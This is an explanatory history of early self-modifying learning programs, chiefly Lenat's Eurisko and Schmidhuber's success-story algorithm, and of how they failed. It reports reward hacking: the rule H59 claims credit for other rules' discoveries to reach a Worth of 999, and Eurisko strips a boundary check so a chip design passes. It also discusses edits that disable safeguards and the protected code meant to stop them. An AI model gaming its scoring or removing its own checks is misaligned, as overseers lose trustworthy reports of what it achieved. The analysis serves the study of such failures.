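# Self-referential learners before the Gödel machine and the lessons of their failures

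## What it means for a program to change how it learns

A self-referential learner is a computer program that can change its own learning procedure. Most learning programs use a fixed procedure, written by a programmer, to turn experience into better behaviour. Between 1976 and 1997, a few artificial intelligence researchers built self-referential learners. The two best-documented efforts are by Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko at Stanford University, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who began in Munich and later worked at the IDSIA institute in Lugano. Both wanted programs that would get better at learning as well as at their tasks, and both had to find a way to stop such a program from damaging itself.

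### Knowledge, learning procedure and scoring

A program that has to get out of mazes might have four search rules: follow the left-hand wall, follow the right-hand wall, walk straight until blocked and then turn left, or turn at random. Each rule has a score that starts at 500. The program picks a rule with probability proportional to its score, and it may switch rules partway through a maze. When the run ends, a scoring routine checks whether the program reached the exit within 100 steps. If it did, an update routine adds 10 points to the score of the rule that ran last. Otherwise, the routine subtracts 10.

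Suppose the left-wall rule gets the program out of the maze six times in ten. If a rule gains 10 points for each escape and loses 10 for each failure, this rule's score rises by an average of 2 points a run (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). Random turning succeeds three times in ten and loses an average of 4 points a run, so the program soon hardly ever turns at random. It has learned something about mazes, and every learning program changes in this way.

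If the program edits its update routine to replace the 10 with a 50, the left-wall rule gains 10 points a run and random turning loses 20. The preference forms five times as fast, but a streak of bad luck also distorts the scores five times as much. The program could also make a deeper edit, sharing the points among all the rules that ran instead of giving them to the last. Either edit changes how the program learns, and whether it helps depends on the mazes.

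Suppose, finally, that the program edits the scoring routine so that every run counts as a success. All four rules, including the useless ones, now gain 10 points a run. The scores climb faster than ever, but the program escapes no more mazes than before. (A rule that writes 999 beside its own name inflates its score more directly.) This mistake is worse than a badly chosen 50 because the scores would still show a drop in escapes if only the update routine were bad, and now they can't.

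Schmidhuber, Zhao and Schraudolph (1997), in *Reinforcement learning with self-modifying policies*, name most of these parts. They call everything in a learner that can change its policy, and the policy determines what the learner does next. In the maze program, the policy is at first just the four scores. A learning algorithm is whatever modifies the policy, which here is the update routine. Once the program can edit the update routine, that routine is also part of the policy, and they call the policy self-modifying. The scoring routine is the evaluator, the part of a system that scores results and so determines which changes survive.

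The meaning of "learning to learn" varies more. The same paper applies it wherever experience can improve the learning algorithm itself. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, reserve the phrase for a learner that can compare learning methods, measures how its early learning affects its later learning, and uses those measurements to choose methods. A maze program that stumbles on 50 and happens to do better has not learned to learn, but one that logs its escapes before and after the edit, and keeps the 50 because the log improved, has at least made a start. Schmidhuber (2020), in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)*, complains that others use "metalearning" too loosely and excludes programs that merely tune a few numbers, such as by swapping 10 for 50. He requires a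 learning algorithm written in a general programming language, with instructions that can alter that algorithm in any computable way.

### Why a fixed learner seemed too little

Lenat had a practical reason for letting a program change its own update routine, despite the risks. Before Eurisko he had written AM, a program that started from elementary set theory and looked for new mathematical concepts using 243 heuristics, which are rules of thumb with conditions and actions. *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown) describes how some heuristics steered the search towards promising topics while others judged the finds for usefulness and interest, so AM's evaluator was made of heuristics like the rest of the program. AM worked its way from sets to arithmetic and eventually stopped making discoveries. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) attributes this to its inability to find new heuristics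 for the new fields it had opened up. When it reached number theory, it was still using the heuristics he had written for sets. The remedy was to add heuristics to the subjects the program explored, which Lenat reports was much harder than he had expected.

In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) argued that no small set of algorithms captures what learning is, because a good learner needs more strategies than anyone could write down in advance, and a sense of when each one applies. He proposed a system that treats every problem as at least two problems, the problem itself and the improvement of whatever strategy the system is using on it. In *A Neural Network That Embeds Its Own Meta-Levels*, Schmidhuber (1993) made the same complaint about neural networks, which store what they have learned in numerical connection strengths, or weights.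 He pointed out that once a programmer has fixed the rule for adjusting the weights, the rule cannot adapt to the kind of problem the network meets. People seem to manage better. *A 'Self-Referential' Weight Matrix* opens with the observation that they reflect on how they study and adjust it to the subject.

There is also a mathematical reason why any fixed learner must have blind spots. Suppose an unknown rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each of the eight possible strings of three binary digits. There are 2⁸ = 256 such rules. After a learner has seen the right answers for seven of the strings, exactly two rules still fit, and they disagree about the eighth. Averaged over all 256 rules, then, no learner can beat a coin toss on the string it has not seen. Schmidhuber (1994), in *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies*, states more generally that for almost all relations between strings, access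 to the seen answers does not shorten the shortest program that computes the unseen ones.

Learning works in practice because the world is much more regular than that, and because each learner favors certain answers in advance. This preference is called inductive bias. The maze program credits only the rule that ran last, so its bias suits mazes in which the final stretch determines success. In a maze where success depends on the first turn, it will credit the wrong rule, and it will keep doing so however long it runs, because experience never changes its update routine.

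The coin-toss argument also limits how much self-modification can help. Schmidhuber grants that someone can always construct an environment in which past experience is worthless, and that his method does nothing there. He also grants that a program that searches for learning strategies as well as solutions has more to search through, and that an ordinary algorithm with the right bias will beat it on many toy tasks. It is still reasonable to claim that a program that can rewrite its learning procedure may come to exploit regularities that the programmer did not foresee and that a program with a fixed procedure might never exploit. But it may not find the right rewrite in a sensible amount of time. In his 1987 thesis, Schmidhuber concedes that the computers of the day fell clearly short of what his more ambitious proposal needed.

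### Who gets the credit

Credit assignment means deciding which earlier rule, action or change deserves credit for a later success. Suppose the maze program follows the left-hand wall for 80 steps, switches to walking straight, and reaches the exit three steps later. Its update routine gives all 10 points to walking straight, which contributed very little. Every learner that takes a sequence of actions has some version of this problem.

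Changes to the learning procedure are considerably harder to evaluate, because their effects arrive late and mixed up with everything else. Say the program adopts the 50 at its fortieth maze and is escaping noticeably faster by its two-hundredth. It has made dozens of other edits in between, and the mazes may have become easier. It cannot repeat the same 160 mazes without the edit to compare the results. Schmidhuber acknowledges that such a system never has proof that a particular self-change caused a gain, and can only generalise from its single run of experience. Two changes that do harm separately can also help together, so a program that tests each one alone may discard a useful pair. An early change also affects which later changes the program makes, so it may deserve part of the credit for the gains they bring.

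One response is to leave the maze program as it was and add a second program to supervise it. The supervisor tries steps of 5, 10 and 50 points for 100 mazes each and keeps whichever gives the most escapes. Engineers do this all the time, and it often helps. But if steps of 10 yield 61 escapes and steps of 50 yield 64, the difference is probably luck, since chance alone typically moves the count by about five either way when the success rate is about 60 per cent. Someone also chose the 100 mazes, the three candidates and the rule of keeping the highest count. If those choices are poor, a third program will have to improve them, and a fourth will have to judge the third. An added level, in Schmidhuber's words, "typically just defers the credit assignment problem". His thesis had proposed a potentially endless stack of programs that improve the programs beneath them, but he came to find the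 explicit levels unnatural and looked for a way to collapse them into one.

Lenat didn't use the stack in Eurisko either. Each heuristic in Eurisko is itself a concept, so a heuristic that works on concepts can also work on heuristics, and Lenat saw no need for a separate class of rules about rules.

Merging the levels removes the regress of supervisors, but something must still determine which changes helped. If the program can edit how its changes are judged, it can get ahead by writing 999 beside its own name. Schmidhuber recognized in 1993 that a designer cannot make everything in a learner adaptive. Algorithms that lead to better evaluations must always win out over the others, and the system must not be able to change this rule, which he calls the "basic rule of the game".

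### Unguarded self-modification

The danger is unguarded self-modification, in which a program's changes to itself take effect without passing a test that the program cannot alter. The maze program could have a routine that compares escapes per hour before and after each edit to the update procedure, and reverses the edit if the rate has not risen. This routine is a guard only if it sits in protected code, which the rest of the program can run but not change. Otherwise, an edit could disable the comparison and then make any other change, even though the routine was originally identical.

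So the definition depends on where the test sits, not on how good it is. A protected test may measure the wrong thing or run on too few mazes, and bad changes will then get past it. The test can come before the change, or after it if the test can still undo what the program did. An unguarded program may run for weeks without trouble, but nothing in it rules out an edit that ruins the scoring.

### Two lines of work

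Lenat's line of research is symbolic. He conceived Eurisko in 1976 and reported on it at length in 1983. By then he had applied it to mathematics, computer chip design and a war game with fleets of spaceships, among other things. Eurisko stores its knowledge in readable records, one for each concept or heuristic, and its heuristics can edit one another's records. Each record includes a score for how useful that concept or heuristic has been.

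Schmidhuber's line of work is driven by reward, a number that the program occasionally receives from its environment and tries to accumulate as fast as it can. His 1987 thesis names Eurisko among its inspirations, though the systems that followed look quite different. They progressed from neural networks that could change their own weights to incremental self-improvement, in which a policy written in a small programming language edits itself. A fixed routine, the success-story algorithm, undoes edits that are not followed by faster reward. Schmidhuber thought that earlier attempts at self-reference, including Eurisko, either left too much of the system that the program could not change or had no convincing way of assigning credit across the whole system. In 2003, some years after the last of these systems, he turned to the Gödel machine, a design for a program that rewrites its own code only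 after proving that the rewrite is useful.

Both lines failed, in different senses. Eurisko's heuristics had access to the code that scored them, and one heuristic corrupted the scoring by listing itself as a contributor to discoveries it had not made. Lenat eventually blocked the heuristics from a small part of the program. He also reports that letting Eurisko modify its own control code had "always resulted in bugs".

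Incremental self-improvement could not modify its own record-keeping routine. It worked as its designer had hoped, but the tasks were small, such as a maze nine squares by six and a family of five related arithmetic formulas. Schmidhuber and colleagues could not say in general how quickly such a learner would improve. They conceded that the success-story algorithm makes little sense where reward keeps falling whatever the learner does. The algorithm also has to assume, from one check to the next, that a change that has helped so far will keep helping.

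## How Eurisko's rules rewrote other rules, 1976 to 1983

### Why AM ran out of discoveries

Eurisko began as a repair to AM, the mathematics program that Lenat wrote for his doctorate. *AM* (Lenat, 1976) describes a program that started with 115 concepts from set theory, each a form with about 25 fields for things like definition, examples and generalisations. Most fields were blank. The program's only activity was to choose a blank field and use its heuristics to fill it in. In doing so it sometimes defined a new concept, which added more blank fields.

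One of AM's early tasks was to find examples of equal sets. It drew pairs of sets at random, and almost none were equal. One of its heuristics was to try looser versions of any test that rarely succeeded. AM's equality test removed an element from each set, checked that the two elements were the same, and repeated this until the sets were empty. AM dropped the check, which left a test of whether two sets run out at the same time, and so whether they are the same size. From there AM reached counting, arithmetic and prime numbers.

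AM's discoveries then became less frequent. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) counts 125 acceptable concepts among the first 200 that AM defined, meaning that mathematicians already had a name for them and AM had made a nontrivial conjecture about them. He counts 29 among the next 300, which included concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even.

Lenat tried patching AM by hand. He had seen that its conjectures linking primes with addition were all useless, so he added a heuristic to that effect and ran the program again. AM produced the same 29 good concepts, with 260 poor ones instead of 271. A more general heuristic, which favoured conjectures linking a concept to the operations behind its definition, cut the poor ones to 220 but lost two of the good ones. This raised the success rate from 9 to 11 per cent. Lenat concluded that AM would need a few tens of new heuristics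 to keep up its early rate for just the next few hundred concepts.

AM could not write its own heuristics. They ran together in large pieces of program, and their conditions could be any code in Lisp, the programming language Lenat used, so AM had no practical way to inspect them. Lenat admits that he had not foreseen the need. His intuition in 1976 was that the right ten rules about rules would make up for this lack, and he spent the next six years working on the problem.

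### Heuristics as records

Lenat kept Eurisko's source code to himself, and *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* notes that his papers avoid technical implementation details. The rest of this section therefore relies on Lenat's own descriptions of Eurisko.

Each of Eurisko's records is a unit, and each named field in it is a slot. Lenat prints the unit for the heuristic that led AM from equality to size. A simplified version looks like this, where P stands for whatever test the heuristic is examining:

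| Slot | Contents |
|---|---|
| Name | Generalize-rare-predicate |
| If truly relevant | P succeeds less than 5 per cent as often as the average test |
| If resources available | at least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 memory cells |
| Then add task | find generalisations of P |
| Then modify slots | cut the Worth of P by 10 per cent and of its specialisations by 50; raise the Worth of its generalisations by 20 |
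| Worth | 600 |
| Origin | specialisation of Modify-predicate, 1 June 1978 |
| History | one good example, one bad; average run 9.4 seconds |

This heuristic proposes work and also changes the scores of other units. A unit's score, from 0 to 1000, is stored in its Worth slot, which is a slot like any other, and heuristics write to it constantly.

Eurisko keeps two scores for units that describe things outside the program. Lenat's example is the energy gun, a weapon in the war game that Eurisko played. Worth measures how useful the gun is on a ship, and it fell from 500 to 100 as simulated battles showed that enough armour made ships immune to it. MyWorth measures how useful the gun's record in the program has been to Eurisko, and it fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time looking for analogies between the gun and other weapons and found nothing useful. The prefix "My" always marks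 a fact about the record. MyCreator, for instance, names the person who typed the unit in or the heuristic that made it.

Kinds of slot have units too. The unit for IsA, the slot that lists the classes a thing belongs to, has a definition, a creation date and a Worth. So a heuristic can propose a new kind of slot in much the same way as it proposes a new kind of number, and by 1982 Eurisko had almost a thousand kinds of slot.

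### Select, execute, post-mortem

Eurisko divides its work into topics, such as number theory or games. Each topic has an agenda, which lists tasks in order of priority. A typical task is to find some prime numbers that are also palindromes. The program runs three nested loops, each of which selects something, executes it, and then performs a post-mortem. The outer loop picks a topic and stays with it for minutes or, rarely, days of processor time. The middle loop picks a task from that topic's agenda, and the inner loop picks a heuristic that may help and runs it.

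Every task on Eurisko's agenda comes with reasons for doing it, and some of them may no longer hold by the time the task reaches the top. Eurisko therefore recalculates the top task's rating before starting it. If the new rating is below that of the second task, Eurisko puts the first task back in the list and repeats the check with the new top task. It can ignore the tasks further down because recalculating almost never raises a rating.

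To work on a task about primes, Eurisko gathers the heuristics attached to primes, then those attached to numbers, and so on up to the most general concepts, since whatever applies to numbers should also apply to primes. A heuristic has a quick test, If-Potentially-Relevant, which rules out clearly irrelevant cases before the slower If-Truly-Relevant test runs. Work stops when the time or memory allotted runs out, or when no heuristics are left to run.

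In the post-mortem of a task, Eurisko counts how many heuristics succeeded, tallies the resources they used, and re-examines the reasons for the task. It usually returns a failed task to the agenda, where possible with new tasks that might remove the obstacles. The post-mortem for a single heuristic is much cruder, recording little more than the time and space used and the new units created, which gives little basis for assigning credit. If a heuristic's product turns out to be valuable hours later, Eurisko can presumably credit the heuristic only if some record still links the two.

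Lenat stored the loop itself as a unit, with the three nested loops as special cases of it, because he wanted Eurisko to be able to improve its own control code.

### One kind of rule

Eurisko could do without separate rules about rules because its heuristics could also apply to heuristics. For example, one heuristic lowers an operation's Worth when the results of performing it have always been numerous and worthless. The same rule applies whether the operation is the composition of two mathematical functions or the heuristic that recommends drawing a diagram, since running a heuristic is also an operation with results.

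Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, calls this the project's fundamental assumption: discovering heuristics is qualitatively similar to discovering mathematical concepts.

Some of Eurisko's heuristics exist mainly to write others. One looks for two slots of a unit that can hold the same type of value, and creates a heuristic that recommends studying cases where the two values are equal. When applied to the two input slots of the unit for functions, it produces the advice to study *f*(*x*, *x*), which turns multiplication into squaring and addition into doubling. When applied to an input and the output, it produces the advice to look for inputs that a function returns unchanged, called fixed points.

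A heuristic could also rewrite itself. Rule R26 triggered a lot of computation whenever it ran. Eurisko applied R26 to itself and produced a copy that also required plenty of processor time to be available before the next task. The copy did better, so its Worth rose while the original's fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original. Eurisko made this replacement through its ordinary scoring, with no special mechanism for self-modification.

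Eurisko later defined a separate class for rules that can operate on other rules. It kept the distinction because running one of these rules on another rule usually took much longer than running it on an ordinary concept. In hindsight, Lenat agreed with the distinction. A program can test a new kind of number by looking at some numbers, but to test a new heuristic it may have to create and test a dozen concepts, which takes about ten times as much effort. The rules in the new class still ran on both rules and ordinary concepts.

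### What happened to H12

The fullest example of a heuristic being rewritten is H12. It had done well, so another heuristic, for generalising any operator with many successes, put a task on the agenda to generalise it. When the task reached the top, many heuristics applied to it, and several created variants. One of them replaced AND, the main connective in H12's If-Potentially-Relevant slot, with OR.

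Lenat doesn't spell out what H12 did, but his 1982 paper tells a very similar story about a heuristic whose quick test checks that the task is to specialise some concept and that no slot to specialise has yet been chosen. If the AND between these conditions became an OR, the test would succeed whenever either one held. The new version of H12, called H12′, likewise passed the quick test much more often than H12. It passed the slower test no more often, and the quick test took about as long as before, so all the extra passes were wasted effort.

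Eurisko detected this and deleted H12′. It then wrote several heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake if it had existed earlier:

- never replace AND by OR in an If slot of a heuristic;
- never generalise the If-Potentially-Relevant slot of a heuristic;
- never change the main connective in a slot.

These prohibitions can't all be the right lesson, since one failure fits any number of them. Eurisko treated most of them as probably wrong or at least too broad. It obeyed each one only with some probability and kept detailed records of how they performed, which at least left cases where a prohibition was obeyed and cases where it wasn't to compare. The first and a variant of the second stayed permanently.

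The damage was worse in the 1982 story. Eurisko weakened the test by dropping its second part, so the mutant heuristic kept firing even after a slot had been chosen and continuously produced new tasks and concepts. Another heuristic responded to the sudden buildup of uninvestigated concepts, and Eurisko destroyed the mutant. It again wrote a prohibition, this time against replacing "and" with anything else in a heuristic's condition.

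Lenat also reports testing whether such lessons help. The same heuristic makes specialised versions of anything that is only occasionally useful. It was itself only occasionally useful, so Eurisko applied it to itself. Lenat sorted the results. He then restarted the program with the four new heuristics that Eurisko had scored highest, including the ban on replacing "and", and sorted the results again.

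| Variants of the heuristic | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| More specialised and potentially useful | 2 | 2 |
| Apparently different but identical in effect | 4 | 4 |
| Same actions, applied less often | 180 | 9 |
| So specialised that they would never fire | 107 | 20 |
| Wrong and harmful | 5 | 4 |

The number of tasks fell from 500 to 75, and the processor time from 34 minutes to 9. The saving is real, but Lenat measured it on the same problem that had produced the four heuristics, which is the easiest possible test for them. The heuristics made no useful variants that the first run had missed. Nearly all the gain came from suppressing obvious rubbish, and Lenat found no way to remove any of the four harmful variants except by writing pruning rules by hand.

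### Why the code had to be short

For the first few years, Eurisko produced nothing even this good. Lenat had applied AM-style heuristics to each other, and the results were repeatedly terrible. He began his explanation with why AM had worked.

AM stored the definition of each mathematical concept as a short piece of Lisp. The code for a set of sets means "*s* is a set, and every member of *s* is a set". Replacing "set" with "list" would give AM the definition of a list of lists, which is also worth studying. AM made such changes without understanding the code, then examined the resulting concepts. Simple mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp, so a small change to the code for one often produces another. Lenat writes that AM was really exploring the space of small Lisp tests, and that in this light its success looks "much more like a fluke".

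*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) treats much of AM's apparent fertility as an artefact of the encoding. It argues that a claim that something new has emerged needs an experiment in which researchers remove a component and see what is lost, because an observer's impression is not enough.

The lucky fit did not extend to heuristics. In the early versions of Eurisko, a heuristic was nominally a unit, but it had one slot for its conditions and another for its actions, and either could hold more than a page of Lisp. A blind edit to a page of code almost always produces a useless or harmful rule. In the 1982 paper, Lenat supposes that a typical heuristic in AM's area of mathematics has about 20 blanks, with about 100 possible entries for each. That makes 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, well-formed heuristics, nearly all of them worthless. A fragment with two blanks has only 10,000 versions, and a program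 can try a fair number of those.

Lenat therefore broke the heuristics into smaller pieces. Many of them printed a message just before they finished, so he created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint and moved the printing commands there. He did the same for one category of test or action after another until the two big slots had disappeared and the average piece of code in a slot had shrunk from 60 lines to 3. The same editing operators then began to produce good heuristics, partly because the pieces were smaller and partly because each slot gave the editing rules information about the code in it. Code in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts, for example, has a known purpose and format, and should take about 10 seconds for each unit it defines.

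A new heuristic can be a single word if the program has the right slots. Eurisko had defined prime numbers using divisors, and the interesting conjectures about primes turned out to involve divisors. After finding the same pattern in several other concepts, it added one entry to the unit for the Defined-Using slot. This entry made Defined-Using a special case of the slot that lists promising partners for conjectures. From then on, whenever Eurisko defined one concept in terms of another, it looked for conjectures connecting them.

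Eurisko also learned to split slots on its own. While designing computer chips, it filled the slot that listed a device's parts with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries. A heuristic for overfull slots fired, and Eurisko replaced the list with separate slots for gates, doped regions, wires and so on.

This changed Lenat's account of why AM had stalled. In 1976 he blamed the lack of new heuristics. By 1983 he also blamed a mismatch between AM's operators and its later definitions, which had grown from a couple of lines to half a page. He now thought a representation matched to the editing operators was even more necessary than new heuristics.

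The account is plausible, and the H12 story fits it, since Eurisko could find and swap that AND only because the test had its own slot. But the evidence is weaker than the argument. Lenat doesn't compare results for the same heuristics in long and short form. He says that the operators came to produce a high percentage of winners, but the version that made 2 useful variants out of 298 already stored its heuristics in slots. Lenat and the program kept adding slots after that, so the rate may have improved. He also concedes that he drew his criteria for a suitable domain, including a natural representation, from the successes and failures he then used them to explain.

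### Five hundred hours of mathematics

Elementary mathematics was a direct test of the remedy because AM had stopped making useful discoveries there. Lenat gave Eurisko the same set theory concepts that AM had started with, and 50 heuristics that covered most of what AM's 243 had done. He had worked out the condensed set with the mathematician Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. Eurisko repeated many of AM's results. It spent about half its time defining useful objects and operations, a quarter on awful concepts, and the last quarter trying to create heuristics and slots. These attempts were rare, but each took a long time.

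Number theory concepts came next. Eurisko discovered most of them, and Lenat then refined them, for example by replacing a slow factoring method with a fast one. Starting from about 200 mathematical concepts, the program ran for about 500 hours and considered another thousand. It judged 200 of the new concepts interesting, and people who later inspected them agreed. The interesting concepts included 11 heuristics and 7 new kinds of slot, 4 of which only a heuristic could have.

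Lenat quotes a heuristic that Eurisko learned from experience with number theory: if an inverse function is going to be used even once, it is usually worth searching for a fast way to compute it. Multiplying two numbers is quick, but the inverse, finding all the ways to factor a number, took so long that looking for a better method would have saved time. Lenat thought the program would have run better with this heuristic from the start.

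But this advice is about computing in general, whereas AM had lacked a feel for numbers, such as a reason to expect more from primes and multiplication than from primes and addition. Lenat reports, "sadly", that Eurisko devised no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory, so it did not fix AM's weakness in the mathematics AM had explored. He suggests that either great minds had left little there for shallow induction to find, or he had organised Eurisko's mathematical knowledge too rigidly. We can't tell from the run which explanation is correct. He thought Eurisko did much better in less explored fields, above all chip design and the war game.

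### Eurisko edits its own program

Lenat also made Lisp programming one of Eurisko's subjects. He created units for 200 of the most common functions in Interlisp, the version of Lisp he was using. About half of Eurisko's own functions also had units, so the program could study and change its own code.

Lisp has two tests for whether things are the same. EQUAL compares contents, while EQ checks whether two names refer to the same object in memory, which is faster. If a program builds the list (1 2) twice, the two lists are EQUAL but not EQ. Eurisko started with a unit for each test and no recorded link between them. It collected examples and conjectured, correctly, that EQ is a stricter version of EQUAL. It then used one of its heuristics to propose putting an EQ test in front of EQUAL to speed it up. The extra test helped only because Interlisp had a small bug, soon fixed, that made EQUAL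 slow on identical objects.

Eurisko then searched its own code for places where it could replace EQUAL with EQ. Now and then this improved the program, but most of the replacements introduced bugs, because comparisons of two separately built lists that used to succeed would now fail. Replacing EQ with EQUAL was mostly useless. Eurisko did extract a reasonable rule for programmers, which is to use EQ instead of EQUAL where possible, though it is hard to know where that is.

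Eurisko also began replacing APPEND, which joins two lists by copying, with NCONC, which joins them by altering the first list. NCONC is faster, but it changes the first list for any other part of the program that relies on it. After these cases, Eurisko defined a class of functions that are fast but dangerous, a concept Lenat considered useful for Interlisp programmers.

Eurisko's next step did more harm. It looked for objects that can be EQUAL without being EQ, then defined all other objects as a class. This class was Lisp's atoms, the indivisible symbols from which programs build lists. A list has a part called the CDR, which holds everything after the first element. An atom has no such remainder, and overwriting its CDR damages the Lisp environment running the program. Once Eurisko had the concept of an atom, it began overwriting atoms' CDRs, and Lenat found it hard to stop. This self-modification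 was unguarded, since the heuristics had full access to the program's code.

Removing conditions was also risky. Programmers often write AND to mean "check this first, and only then try that", as in "the list is not empty, and its first element is prime". Without the first check, the second can crash. Eurisko learned from its errors to distinguish this use of AND from the harmless kind. But Lenat describes a case in chip design where removing conditions caused no crash. Eurisko had removed the ones that kept a search for neighbouring regions inside the edges of a grid, so the right-hand edge joined up with the left, and a remarkably small memory cell appeared to work. People found the bug when they looked closely, although Lenat notes that the design would be valid on a Möbius strip. He tells this as a happy accident, but the program had also broken the check that its own designs had to pass,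 which made its result look better.

Lenat concluded that a large program is in "a kind of unstable equilibrium", in which most small changes either do nothing or are catastrophic. Eurisko succeeded at programming only with functions that he had already divided into slots.

Eurisko's control code was also stored in a unit, but every change to it caused bugs, which Lenat attributed to an inadequate mastery of programming and of models of learning, among other things. The unit was still useful because Eurisko could use it to explain what it was doing and to catch new heuristics whose quick test took longer than their slow one. Eurisko also kept average running times for its functions, which helped it detect infinite loops. These were a regular problem in long runs because a mutant heuristic would sometimes recreate the conditions that triggered it. All these checks depended on working control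 code, so a bad edit to the main loop could prevent the post-mortems that would otherwise expose a heuristic that wasted time.

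## The Eurisko rule that claimed credit for other rules' discoveries

### A Worth of 999

When Eurisko damaged its main loop or its Lisp environment, the problem was usually visible, but the heuristic H59 caused trouble while everything seemed to be going well. It was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, and it quickly reached a Worth of 999 out of 1000. Lenat and his colleagues examined it with some excitement, but at first they could not work out what it was doing that was so good.

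They found out by monitoring the rule, H59, while it ran. Eurisko regularly produced conjectures, such as that EQ is a stricter version of EQUAL, and recorded which heuristics had discovered them. Whenever a conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat tells the story in one paragraph of his 1983 paper, as an example of the odd bugs that appear once a program learns heuristics as well as facts. He gives no date, but H59 probably predates June 1981 if the heuristics are numbered in order of creation. He added H61 to H63 by hand for the war game, whose records date from that month.

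### How a signature became a score

Eurisko's heuristics could edit the record that gave them credit. A heuristic that creates something has to record that it did so, but Eurisko's heuristics could also write to units they had not helped create. Evidently nothing checked the names in the record against a log of which heuristics had actually run.

Eurisko must then have used this record in its scoring. Lenat gives no formula linking credit to Worth, but signing is the only thing he reports H59 doing, and it is hard to see how else the rule could have reached 999. Elsewhere in the paper, Worth clearly follows success. Lenat explains that some very general search methods in Eurisko, such as generating candidates and testing them, had low Worths because they had rarely produced anything useful.

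A heuristic's Worth affected whether it ran and survived. When several heuristics applied to a task, Eurisko preferred the one with the highest Worth, other things being equal. It had archived the original R26 after an improved copy outscored it. Eurisko also tried to generalise heuristics with many successes, as it did with H12, so H59's false record could have led it to write more rules like H59. Lenat does not mention any such rules.

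Each time H59 claimed credit for a discovery, its Worth rose, which gave it more chances to run and claim credit again. It never had to find anything itself, but it needed other heuristics to keep making discoveries. *Comparative Ecology* (Miller and Drexler, 1988) describes Eurisko as an ecosystem in which heuristics compete for processing time, and counts H59 among its parasites.

The scoring formula and numbers in this example are invented, not Lenat's, but they show how large the advantage can be. Suppose every rule starts with a Worth of 500. When a conjecture turns out well, each rule listed as a discoverer gains a tenth of the difference between its Worth and 1000. When a conjecture turns out badly, the rule that discovered it loses a tenth of its Worth.

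An honest rule makes 12 conjectures in a day, every fourth one fails, and it ends on 650 points. Over the same day, Eurisko's rules together produce 60 good conjectures, and a signing rule adds its name to all 60 and to none of the bad ones. Its gap from the 1,000-point maximum shrinks from 500 to 500 × 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.9, so it ends on 999. Even if all 12 of the honest rule's conjectures were right, it would reach only 859.

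An obvious fix is to divide the credit among the rules named on the list. If each good conjecture has one real discoverer, that rule shares its credit equally with the rule that added its own name, and each closes a twentieth of its gap instead of a tenth.

| Scoring method in the illustration | Honest rule | Signing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit for every name | 650 | 999 |
| Credit divided among the names | 534 | 977 |

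The repair takes 22 points from the signing rule and 116 from the honest rule, so it does more harm to the rule it was supposed to help. Eurisko makes 60 good discoveries in both versions, and deleting the signing rule would not change them. Comparing the discoveries made with and without the signing rule would show that it contributes nothing to them, but a program that only adds up credits never makes that comparison.

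### Why the repair was hard

Lenat reports that this kind of trick was particularly hard to prevent. Deleting H59 would have left other rules able to do the same thing. Eurisko wrote itself a prohibition after H12′, the altered copy of H12, failed, and it could have written another against claiming credit for other rules' discoveries. But that prohibition would have been another heuristic with its own Worth, which other heuristics could edit or outscore.

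Lenat points out that the rules' access to Eurisko's code extended to any safeguard he might add. For example, a programmer might add a check that consults a log before a rule's name is added to a conjecture, and blocks the addition if the rule was not running when the conjecture appeared. A rule could change either the check or the log.

Eurisko could disable the check by accident. It made changes all the time, many of them nearly blind, and one that disabled the check would let rules that claimed credit for others' discoveries score well again. If Eurisko also credited whatever had made the change, the scoring would reward the removal of its own safeguard.

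Lenat finally set aside a small "meta-level" of code that Eurisko's heuristics could not change. Until then, the program's self-modification had been unguarded.

Lenat doesn't say what he put in the protected part, which matters because protecting only the arithmetic would not have stopped H59. In the illustration above, the signing rule never touches the scoring formula, which correctly calculates scores from a false list of names. The protected part would also have to control what can write to the list, for example by having the code that runs the heuristics record their names itself.

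In Miller and Drexler's slightly different account of the repair, Lenat froze certain heuristics that judge or create others and tuned further sets of them by hand. They argue that this solves the problem only if everything that assigns value is frozen. For example, one unfrozen heuristic might tend to rate conjectures about primes highly, while another makes such conjectures. If the second adds the first one's name to its discoveries, the first gains Worth, runs more often, and gives more high ratings to conjectures about primes. Both heuristics benefit, although neither has credited itself. Miller and Drexler call this credit a kickback, which increases the influence of a heuristic that already favours the second one's conjectures.

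Freezing every part of Eurisko that evaluates heuristics would block such arrangements, but much of the program would then lose the ability to adapt, which Lenat had added after AM. Miller and Drexler instead propose that each heuristic pay money for its processor time and for the services of other heuristics. Part of each payment for a service would go to the heuristics that had created the provider, in shares agreed beforehand, so a heuristic whose name was added as a creator afterwards would earn nothing. Two heuristics that rated each other highly would only pass the same money back and forth while processing charges used it up, since new money would come from outside, as payment for results.

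This is a neat answer to H59, but it still needs protected code. The rules must not be able to print money or take it from one another, and Miller and Drexler want the system to enforce both restrictions like laws of physics. The protected part would be simpler than a collection of frozen judges and would contain no criteria for what is interesting. Miller and Drexler also admit that markets leave room for fraud, which buyers would have to learn to detect. They offer many of the paper's points as hypotheses to test and report no trial of a Eurisko built this way.

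Lenat prints other heuristics in detail but not the text of H59. He doesn't say which rule created it, what it was a variant of, or how long it ran before anyone noticed. He also doesn't describe any test of the repair, such as restarting the program with H59 in place to see whether its Worth still rose. His paper is good evidence that a rule inflated its score in this way and that he responded by protecting some code, but it contains almost no evidence about how often such rules arose or how well the protection worked. The program files that have since come to light may help answer those questions.

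### The rule against machine-made rules

After H59, Lenat describes a bug he considered even stranger. In an experiment he calls daring but ill-advised, Eurisko created a heuristic that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and should be eliminated. That heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to eliminate, which ended the problem.

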